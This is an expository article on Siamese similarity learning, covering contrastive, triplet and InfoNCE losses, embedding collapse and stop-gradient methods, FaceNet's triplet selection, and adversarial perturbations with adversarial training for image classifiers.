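# Siamese similarity learning with contrastive, triplet and centre losses, from face recognition to invariance to small pixel changes

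## Embeddings, Siamese networks and small image perturbations

Siamese similarity learning trains a neural network so that the distance between two of its outputs measures how alike the two inputs are. It developed through work on verification problems, such as deciding whether two signatures come from the same hand or whether two photographs show the same person, and its best-known training objectives (losses) come largely from face recognition. Image classifiers often change their answer when someone alters a picture's pixels by amounts too small to see, and from 2016 researchers applied the same kind of loss to this problem.

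### Embeddings and verification

An image network takes in an array of pixel values and computes a vector, often a list of a hundred or so numbers. When the purpose of that vector is comparison with other vectors, researchers call it an embedding. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$. The usual comparisons are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two embeddings and the angle $\theta$ between them, and for embeddings scaled to length 1 these carry the same information:

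$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta .$$

The squared distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. A verification system then needs only a threshold, and accepts a pair as a match if the distance falls below it. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) gives an illustration in which a threshold of 1.1 correctly classifies every pair of faces shown, despite large changes of pose and lighting. A lower threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users, so the two error rates have to be considered together.

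*Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, 2005) explains why a classifier with one output per person is poorly suited to recognising faces. A classifier generally needs to know all its categories in advance and needs training examples of each, but a face system meets people who were not in its training data and may have only a few pictures of each. For example, a classifier built for a firm's thousand employees has no output for a person hired next week. A learned distance doesn't require a fixed list of people, so the firm can store one embedding of the new employee and compare later photographs with it.

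In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) describe the same distinction in terms of testing. In a closed-set test, every person also appears in the training set, and classification works well. In an open-set test, the people are usually new, so identifying someone requires a series of verifications, one against each person on file. Perfect open-set accuracy by nearest neighbour requires the largest distance between two images of one person to be smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. This is hard to achieve because one face varies a great deal between photographs and different people can look much alike.

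### The Siamese architecture

The name "Siamese network" comes from a project at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1994). The researchers wanted to check signatures written on a pen tablet, and to store the description of each signer in 80 bytes so that it would fit on the magnetic strip of a credit card. The tablet recorded the pen's path over time, including its movement in the air between strokes. Preprocessing turned each signature into 200 points with up to eight features each, such as position, speed and curvature.

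Two sub-networks then read one signature each. Training could change any of their weights, but both always had the same weights. Each sub-network produced a feature vector (later called an embedding), and a final unit computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The target cosine was 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person, and −0.9 or −1 if one was a forgery. Training used up to 7,701 pairs. Half contained two genuine signatures by the same person, 40% paired a genuine signature with a deliberate forgery, and 10% paired one with another person's ordinary signature, to represent a forger who makes no effort to imitate.

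Because the two copies of the network share weights, every signature passes through the same function. Swapping the inputs therefore leaves the result unchanged, and a vector computed today is comparable with one computed last year. The second copy is needed only for training, so Bromley and colleagues used a single copy to verify signatures. They fitted a normal distribution to the vectors of a person's last six signatures and accepted a new signature if its vector lay close enough to that stored model.

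With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, the best network, the larger of two designs, accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures, rejecting 24 out of 532. The forgeries ranged from obvious to undetectable, since some volunteers practised and others hardly tried. The compact design produced 76 numbers per signature, but half were redundant. The remaining 38, at one byte each, fitted on the card with 38 more that allowed the model to be updated.

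No network can meet the training target of a cosine of −1 for every pair among three different signers. If signer A's vector points opposite to B's, and B's points opposite to C's, then A's and C's point in the same direction. The contrastive loss avoids this problem because it requires only that different inputs lie some minimum distance apart.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

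A distance threshold is useful only if unimportant changes to the input barely move the embedding. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep networks can fail at this. For an image $x$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign $x+r$ to a chosen wrong class. They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. They called these images adversarial examples. In the usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human.

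These changes harm accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. For one small network it was 0.058, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused the same network no errors.

Computer vision researchers had come to use the distance between two images' network features to approximate how different the images look. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this approximation is flawed if the network assigns two images that nobody can tell apart to different classes.

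To study the problem one has to say how large a change the attacker may make. This limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. The most common version caps the change to every single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 lets the attacker change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and do the same independently at every pixel. Many programs rescale values to the range 0 to 1, where the same budget is $8/255 \approx 0.031$.

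Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on a scale of 0 to 255. The MNIST budget is much larger, equivalent to about 76 on the CIFAR-10 scale. Mądry and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 could only reflect a weak attack.

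### One-step and iterative attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. A single linear unit multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, it is $784\,\epsilon m$. If the signs were random and the weights equal in magnitude, the changes would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically shift by only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{784} = 28\,\epsilon m$.

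The same reasoning gives a very cheap attack on a full network. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the pixels shows which way to push each one to make the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

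A single step relies on the loss being close to linear across the whole budget. Where it curves, many small steps do better. The basic iterative method of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) moves each pixel by one level at a time and, after every step, clips the result so that it stays within the budget. For a budget of 8 its rule gives ten steps. Mądry and colleagues used the closely related method of projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from a random point inside the budget:

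$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed one-step adversarial examples as the network changed and gave them half the weight in the loss. On MNIST, with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.25$, this reduced one type of network's error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. By contrast, learning to ignore random changes does little to protect a network from the worst ones. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate on the attacks was still 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by exactly $\pm\epsilon$, and 90.4% when the noise was uniform.

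Mądry and colleagues turned adversarial training into a general statement of the goal. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of perturbations within the budget. Training should then solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep even that loss low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the results. If the worst-case loss is small, no permitted attack can succeed, whatever its method, but nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that gradient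 methods will rarely find anything much worse, though the team conceded that isolated worse points could exist.

The quality of the inner attack matters a good deal. Networks trained on one-step examples at the larger budgets overfitted to that narrow set of attacks and showed no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class, although they could learn the task from ordinary images.

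### Robust accuracy and how to read it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack and on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one with little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send queries. A common black-box method is to build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer to the target.

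For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, at a budget of 8, the choice of test made this much difference:

| Attack | Where the gradients came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
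| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images (black-box) | 86.0% |

The last test alone would have made the network look almost immune. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences tested against weak attacks that stronger attacks later broke, sometimes because the defence had only made the gradients useless to the attacker (gradient masking). NIST therefore asks for adaptive attacks, which testers design for the particular defence.

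For routine comparisons, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed data from the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that data has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 models at that budget still have a clean accuracy about 7.6 points lower, on average, than ordinary networks with the same or a closely related design.

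### Two meanings of "similar"

In face recognition, two images are similar when they show the same person, even if they differ in almost every pixel. One database that Chopra and colleagues used has photographs of each subject taken two weeks apart, some with dark glasses or a scarf across the face. Someone must label each picture with the person's identity before training. In work on small perturbations, two images are similar when one is a copy of the other with each pixel changed by at most a few levels. A program can generate any number of these pairs. A network can succeed at either task and fail at the other. For example, it may match a face behind a scarf but fail to match the same face after an invisible change to the pixels. Another network may ignore every change of that size but still place two photographs of one person far apart.

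## Learning from pairs with the contrastive loss

The contrastive loss works on pairs of inputs and needs only one label per pair, similar or dissimilar. Its standard form comes from Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. Write $D = \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2$ for the distance between the two embeddings, and let $Y$ be 0 for a positive pair and 1 for a negative pair. With a margin $m > 0$, the loss for one pair is

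$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 \;+\; Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0,\; m-D)\big)^2 .$$

Training minimises the sum of the losses over all pairs. Since $Y$ is either 0 or 1, only one term applies to each pair. For a positive pair, the loss is half the squared distance between the two embeddings, so it is zero only when they coincide. For a negative pair closer than the margin $m$, the loss is half the square of the difference between $m$ and the distance. It is zero once the distance reaches $m$.

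With a margin of 1, a positive pair at distance 0.5 has a loss of $\tfrac12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$. A negative pair at distance 0.6 falls short of the margin by 0.4 and has a loss of $\tfrac12 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$. A negative pair at distance 1.2 is beyond the margin, so it has zero loss and contributes no gradient.

Hadsell and colleagues compare the embeddings to masses joined by springs. The spring between a positive pair has a rest length of zero, so it pulls whenever the two are apart. The spring between a negative pair has a rest length of $m$. It pushes when compressed but, unlike a real spring, doesn't pull when stretched. The slope of the loss gives the force, which is $D$ for a positive pair and $m-D$ for a negative pair inside the margin. In the example, the three forces are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

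Each embedding belongs to many pairs, and usually their losses can't all be zero at once. Suppose image B forms positive pairs with both A and C, while A and C form a negative pair with margin 1. The total loss is lowest, at $1/6$, when B lies midway between A and C, which are $2/3$ apart. If all three had the same embedding, the total would be $1/2$. Such conflicts are common when the labels come from nearest neighbours, because a neighbour's neighbour need not be a neighbour.

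The margin sets an arbitrary scale, as LeCun, Hadsell and Chopra point out in their lecture slides, *Learning Similarity Metrics with Invariances*. A network that can double all its outputs can satisfy twice the margin. The size of the margin matters, however, for embeddings of length 1, which can never be more than 2 apart.

### The 2005 loss and the face verifier

A year earlier, the same three researchers had used a different loss to verify faces. Let $E$ be the sum of the absolute differences between two embeddings, and $R$ the largest value that $E$ can take. The loss of Chopra and colleagues was

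$$L = (1-Y)\,\frac{2}{R}E^2 \;+\; Y\,2R\,e^{-2.77E/R} .$$

Here the loss for a negative pair falls from $2R$ when the embeddings coincide to about a sixteenth of that at the largest possible distance, so it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing apart pairs that any threshold would already separate. The 2006 loss is zero for those pairs, and it doesn't need a known upper limit on the distance.

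Chopra and colleagues warned against using the squared distance as $E$ because its gradient vanishes as two embeddings approach each other, so the embeddings of two different people could get stuck if they started out nearly identical. The 2006 loss also uses the unsquared distance in $m-D$, so it pushes a negative pair apart hardest when the two embeddings are closest.

Their face network reduced a greyscale image of 56 by 46 pixels to 50 numbers. For the harder of two experiments, the training images came from 96 people in the AR database, which includes faces with scarves and dark glasses, and 187 people in the FERET database. These images could form 71,628 positive pairs and about 11 million negative ones. The team trained on 140,000 pairs, half of each kind, which included almost every positive pair but fewer than 1% of the negatives. The easier experiment used the AT&T database, which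 has ten pictures each of 40 people, and held back five of the people for testing.

The system verified identity claims using a normal distribution fitted to each person's embeddings, as the earlier signature system did. It fitted each distribution to five images per person on AT&T and 13 on AR. Each test on new people had 500 genuine claims and 4,500 false ones. The table gives the share of genuine claims that the system rejected when the threshold let through 10%, 7.5% or 5% of the false ones.

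| Test | At 10% false acceptances | At 7.5% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 5 people not seen in training | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AR, 40 people not seen in training | 11.0% | 14.6% | 19.0% |
| AR, people seen in training | 0.53% | 0.53% | 0.80% |

Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The AR results are more informative, and the last two rows show how much accuracy depended on whether the person was in the training set. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the system rejected 19% of genuine claims by new people and 0.8% of those by people from the training set. The learned distance did work for new people, which was the purpose of the method, but with far more errors.

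### Collapse and how to prevent it

If training used only positive pairs, the loss would be the average of $\tfrac12 D^2$, and a network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same embedding, for example by setting the weights of its last layer to zero. Both Chopra and colleagues and Hadsell and colleagues warn that this collapse generally happens. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 doesn't prevent it, since they can all be the same unit vector. A collapsed network is perfectly invariant to small pixel changes, but it is useless because it can't tell any images apart.

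Collapse can also be partial. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) describes embeddings in which some of the numbers are the same for every image, or one number can be predicted from others. The second kind is easy to miss because every number still varies from image to image.

Negative pairs with a margin are the oldest safeguard against collapse. Each negative pair adds $\tfrac12 m^2$ to the loss of a collapsed network, so collapse no longer gives the lowest loss.

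A second approach compares one positive with many negatives at once. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, called their loss InfoNCE. Work on images usually applies it to two "views" of one picture, meaning two randomly altered versions such as different crops. Let $u$ and $v_0$ be the embeddings of the two views, and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ the embeddings of $K$ other images. In the form given by *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the loss is the average of

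$$-\log\frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{e^{c_0/\tau}+e^{c_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{c_K/\tau}} ,$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v_i$, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1. The network thus has to pick the true partner out of $K+1$ candidates. If it collapses, every candidate gets the same probability and the loss is $\log(K+1)$, or about 5.5 with 255 negatives. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) traces this loss back to the contrastive loss of 2005 and 2006, and notes that a squared error on positives alone would permit the constant solution.

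InfoNCE has no margin, so every negative contributes to the loss, but a low temperature has a similar effect to a margin because it makes the contribution of distant negatives very small. Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.9 and two negatives have cosines of 0.5 and −0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the nearer negative gets about 1,100 times the weight of the farther one, and the loss is only 0.018. At a temperature of 1, it gets about twice the weight, and the loss is 0.69.

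The choice of negatives also affects what the network learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech and tested how well a simple classifier could identify 41 speech sounds from its output. Accuracy was 65.2% with negatives from the same recording, but 57.3% with negatives from other recordings by a mixture of speakers. A plausible reason is that a network can reject another speaker's recording by the voice alone, without using the speech sounds.

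An ordinary classification loss gives similar protection if labels are available. A network that gives every image the same embedding can only guess the class, which gives an average loss of at least $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ per image with ten equally common classes. According to Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, this protection depends on the labels being fixed. When they let the network also learn a vector for each class, training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose quickly and then fell, even though the loss kept falling, because the class vectors drifted together. In their simplified model, a small share of images that the network can't fit is enough to cause this. A classification loss also does nothing to keep different images of the same class apart, which may be fine for a classifier but would ruin a search for one particular picture.

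A newer option is to penalise embeddings directly for being badly spread out. *LeJEPA* (2025) does this by comparing the embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_n$ in a batch with a standard normal distribution. It projects them onto many random directions $a$ and, for each direction, adds the penalty

$$\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,\mathrm{i}t\,a^{\top}u_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2\,dt .$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected embeddings, which identifies their distribution. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, and the weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. A fully collapsed batch projects to a single point, so it gets a large penalty. *LeJEPA* presents this as eliminating collapse by design. However, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that partial collapse can escape the penalty, in *LeJEPA Features Are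 Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They built batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each that varied in only 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to make the penalty small. A statistical test based on the penalty accepted all of these batches as properly spread, along with 90% of similar batches that varied in only 32 dimensions. Larger batches helped, but adding more random directions didn't.

### Stop-gradient and a predictor

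It came as a surprise that a Siamese network can avoid collapse with no negatives, no labels and no penalty on spread. The simplest method of this kind is SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. Two views of an image pass through the same network $f$ to give $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small extra network $h$, the predictor, then turns each into a prediction of the other, $p_1 = h(z_1)$ and $p_2 = h(z_2)$. The loss is

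$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(p_1,\,\mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(p_2,\,\mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. In the first half, training adjusts the network to move $p_1$ towards $z_2$ while treating $z_2$ as a constant. The second half swaps the roles.

Chen and He trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the labels. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output, reaching 67.7% accuracy. Without stop-gradient, the network collapsed and accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Accuracy was also 0.1% without the predictor. The method worked with batches of 64 to 4,096 images, whereas SimCLR, a leading method based on negatives, needs batches of several thousand to work well.

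Linear networks give the clearest explanation of why both parts are necessary, and a version with one number per view is enough to show it. Suppose the two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an average square of 1, and their product averages 0.8. The network multiplies its input by $a$ and the predictor multiplies the result by $b$. Using squared error, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b\,a\,x_1 - a\,x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\,(b^2 - 1.6\,b + 1).$$

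The bracket is positive for every $b$, so ordinary training can always lower the loss by shrinking $a$, and the network collapses to $a = 0$. With stop-gradient, the target $a\,x_2$ counts as a constant, and $a$ changes at the rate

$$\dot a = a\,b\,(0.8 - b).$$

Now $a$ grows whenever $b$ lies between 0 and 0.8. As the predictor learns, $b$ moves towards 0.8, where $a$ stops growing at a nonzero value. Removing the predictor is equivalent to fixing $b$ at 1. The growth rate of $a$ is then $-0.2a$, so the network collapses despite the stop-gradient.

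*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) proved the two collapse results for linear networks of any width, under some technical conditions. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) later removed the conditions from the proof that training without stop-gradient collapses. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) turned the growth condition into a ratio, which is $0.8/b$ in the example above. A direction in the data survives early training if its ratio exceeds 1, and the number of such directions limits how many dimensions the embeddings can use. This predicted boundary matched the behaviour of more than 800 small models trained on tabular data.

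Researchers agree less about deep networks. Chen and He suggested that SimSiam in effect alternates between fitting the network to a stored target for each image and updating those targets, while the predictor approximates an average over many views. They conceded that this doesn't explain why the network doesn't collapse. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by computing the average explicitly over 10 or 25 views, and the network still collapsed.

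Zhang and colleagues proposed instead that SimSiam works in the same way as negatives. They split each embedding into the average over the batch and a remainder. In a simple loss with one random negative per image, they removed each part of the negative's push in turn. The network collapsed when they removed the push away from the batch average, but accuracy rose from 36.2% to 47.4% when they removed the part specific to that negative. On this evidence, a random negative helps mainly by pushing embeddings away from their common average, and the predictor and stop-gradient produce a similar push while also reducing the correlation between dimensions. The linear analysis by Richemond, Tam and colleagues in *The Edge of Orthogonality* (2023) supports a similar explanation. The best linear predictor is close to an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions unchanged and deletes the rest,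 and stop-gradient helps to keep the learned directions at right angles.

Training with stop-gradient is not guaranteed to avoid collapse. Ponce and colleagues proved that with a squared-error loss, the procedure does not in general minimise any smooth function. If it converges, the result is generally not a collapsed network, but they could not prove that it converges, and in their experiment on video it did not. In 10,000 simulations of a small linear model, 82% of runs with stop-gradient reached a useful solution and the rest went to zero. Yao and colleagues found that stop-gradient stabilised training on MNIST but cautioned that single long runs may occasionally collapse.

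Network size also matters. When Li and colleagues trained SimSiam on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 68.1% accuracy but the smaller ResNet-18 reached only 30.0%, because its embeddings had partly collapsed. Across 22 networks, the training loss alone explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy, while the loss and a measure of collapse together explained 95%. The spread of the embeddings is therefore worth measuring directly when training relies on stop-gradient.

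### The choice of pairs decides the invariance

A loss on pairs doesn't specify what "similar" means, and Hadsell and colleagues tested how much the learned map depends on that definition. They took 3,000 images each of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 from MNIST and trained a small convolutional network to map every image to a point in the plane. In the first run, each image formed positive pairs with its five nearest neighbours by pixel distance, and all other pairs, about 18 million, were negative. Training did not use the digit labels. Test images spread out fairly evenly, with the 4s and 9s in two partly overlapping regions, and an image's position depended mainly on the slant of the handwriting.

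The team then added copies of every digit shifted sideways by 3 and 6 pixels in each direction, making five versions of each. The shift is irrelevant to a human reader, but in pixel distance a shifted 4 is far from the original and closer to other digits shifted by the same amount. The team still chose positive pairs by pixel distance, and the test images formed five separate clusters, one for each position. Each cluster was well organised internally, but the network had learned to sort the images by the digit's position in the frame.

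The next run differed only in its pairs. Each original image now formed positive pairs with its five nearest neighbours, its own four shifted copies and the four shifted copies of each neighbour, 29 partners in all. The five clusters merged into one map in which the digit's position in the image no longer mattered. All versions of a given digit landed close together, even for test digits that the network had never seen.

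The lighting experiment applied the same idea to 972 photographs of a toy airplane, taken from 18 compass directions and 9 heights under 6 lighting conditions. Two photographs counted as similar if they came from neighbouring camera positions, whatever the lighting. A network with 20 hidden units mapped the photographs to points in three dimensions. The test photographs formed a cylinder, with compass direction running around it and camera height along its length. Lighting had no visible effect on the points' positions.

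Well-chosen pairs help only if the function trained on them is flexible enough to use them. When Hadsell and colleagues gave the same airplane neighbours to locally linear embedding, an older method that reconstructs each image as a weighted sum of its neighbours, it still arranged the photographs by lighting.

In the shifted-digit experiment, a positive pair could consist of an image and an altered copy, ten years before researchers used such pairs against small pixel perturbations. LeCun and colleagues write in their slides that the output should not depend on an airplane's illumination or a character's position in the frame. The digit shifts differed from adversarial changes in both size and number. Moving a pen stroke by three pixels turns many black pixels white and vice versa, which is far outside any usual perturbation budget, but there were only four possible shifts and the network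 trained on all of them. An adversary can choose among an enormous number of tiny changes. Hadsell and colleagues tested neither random noise nor attacks.

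## FaceNet and the triplet loss

The contrastive loss treats each pair of images separately and requires every negative pair to be at least the same margin apart. The triplet loss instead takes an anchor image, a positive and a negative, and requires the anchor to be closer to the positive than to the negative by a margin, whatever the absolute distances. FaceNet, the face recognition system that Schroff and colleagues built at Google, popularised this loss in 2015.

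### Relative distances before FaceNet

Schroff and colleagues wrote that they had based FaceNet's triplet loss on large margin nearest neighbour classification, a method nearly ten years older. They also cited a 2004 paper by Schultz and Joachims on learning distances from relative comparisons. They did not claim to have introduced the triplet loss, though researchers often credit FaceNet with doing so, as Zeng (2025) does in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*.

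Large margin nearest neighbour comes from Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul, in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the closest training examples, so its accuracy depends on how it measures distance. Weinberger and colleagues learned a linear map of the inputs that improves this measure. Before training, they gave each example $i$ a few fixed "target neighbours", the closest examples with the same label. With $d_{ij}$ for the squared distance between examples $i$ and $j$ after the map, the cost is

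$$\sum_{i,j} d_{ij} \;+\; c\sum_{i,j,l}\max\big(0,\; 1 + d_{ij} - d_{il}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the target neighbours of $i$, $l$ runs over examples with a different label, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls target neighbours closer. The second is a triplet loss with a margin of 1. On MNIST it covers about 3.3 billion combinations of three digits, but only about 244,000 of them were active constraints. The rest already satisfied the margin.

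Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Fine-grained Image Similarity with Deep Ranking*, applied the idea to a deep network a year before FaceNet. They wanted to improve image search. Someone who searches with a picture of a black car, for example, usually wants a dark grey car to rank above a white one, but a classifier would label all three as cars. Their system passed three images through three copies of a network with shared weights, and their loss has the same form as FaceNet's. James Philbin co-wrote both papers. The 12 million training images in the 2014 paper could form about $1.7\times10^{21}$ triplets, but training converged after about 24 million.

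FaceNet dropped the separate pull term and the fixed target neighbours, so any two photographs of one person could serve as anchor and positive. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017) explain in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* that fixed target neighbours allow one class to form several separate clusters. A nearest-neighbour vote can still work when a class is split this way, but the split harms a search for every picture of one person.

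### The loss and the 128-number embedding

For an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$, FaceNet's loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|f(a)-f(p)\|_2^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|_2^2 + m\big).$$

The margin $m$ was 0.2, and the network scaled every embedding to length 1. Suppose the squared distance from anchor to positive is 0.5. The loss then depends on where the negative lies:

| Squared distance from anchor to negative | Type of negative | Loss |
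|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Hard: closer than the positive | 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Semi-hard: farther than the positive, but within the margin | 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Easy: beyond the margin | 0 |

For vectors of length 1, a margin of 0.2 in squared distance means that the anchor's cosine with the positive must exceed its cosine with the negative by at least 0.1. In ordinary distance, the required gap is larger when the positive is closer to the anchor. If the positive is 0.71 away, the negative must be at least 0.84 away, a gap of 0.13. If the positive is 0.1 away, the negative must be at least 0.46 away, a gap of 0.36.

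The length constraint also stops the network from meeting the margin just by scaling up its outputs. Each embedding had 128 numbers. To compare sizes, Schroff and colleagues measured the validation rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts when the threshold lets through one in 1,000 different-person pairs. It was 86.8% with 64 numbers, 87.9% with 128, 87.7% with 256 and 85.6% with 512, and the differences were not statistically significant. One byte per number was enough, so each face took up 128 bytes, not much more than the 80-byte limit in the 1994 signature project.

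A low triplet loss doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for everybody. Suppose Anna's photographs lie up to 0.9 apart in squared distance, and nobody else's lie closer to them than 1.2. Ben's lie within 0.2 of each other, and a stranger's lies 0.5 away. Every triplet satisfies the margin, but a threshold high enough to accept all of Anna's photographs would also accept the stranger as Ben.

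### How FaceNet chose its triplets

Most triplets soon contribute nothing to training, because the network learns to place the faces of most different people far enough apart. Searching the whole training set for the triplets that violated the margin most was infeasible, and Schroff and colleagues expected that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate such a search. They looked for useful triplets within each batch instead.

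A batch usually held around 1,800 faces. The team sampled about 40 faces per person and added randomly chosen faces as further negatives. The current network computed an embedding for every face in the batch, and each pair of photographs of the same person served as anchor and positive. Forty photographs make 780 such pairs, or 1,560 if either picture can be the anchor. For each pair, the program searched the batch for a semi-hard negative to complete a training triplet. The next batch went through the updated network, so the choice of negatives changed as the network learned. A stranger who was semi-hard early in training would later be easy, and a closer lookalike would be used instead.

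FaceNet used all positive pairs, not just the most distant ones, because training seemed more stable and converged slightly faster at the start, though the team did not compare the two methods side by side. They also tried combining offline triplet selection with selection within batches, but the results were inconclusive. Training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a CPU cluster.

### Why the hardest negatives can cause collapse

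Schroff and colleagues avoided the hardest negatives because these could make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same embedding. Both distances in every triplet are then zero, so the loss on each triplet equals the margin, 0.2. A triplet with a hard negative always has a loss above 0.2, so collapse reduces the loss if training uses only such triplets, which may be why it happens. With semi-hard negatives, the loss is always below 0.2 and collapse would increase it.

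In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) examined individual training steps and found two problems that arise when the anchor and the negative nearly coincide on the unit sphere. Much of the push between them can point off the sphere, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 cancels that part. With squared distances, the push is weak even before rescaling, because it is proportional to the distance. For example, the loss pulls on a positive at distance 0.7 seven times as hard as it pushes on a negative at distance 0.1.

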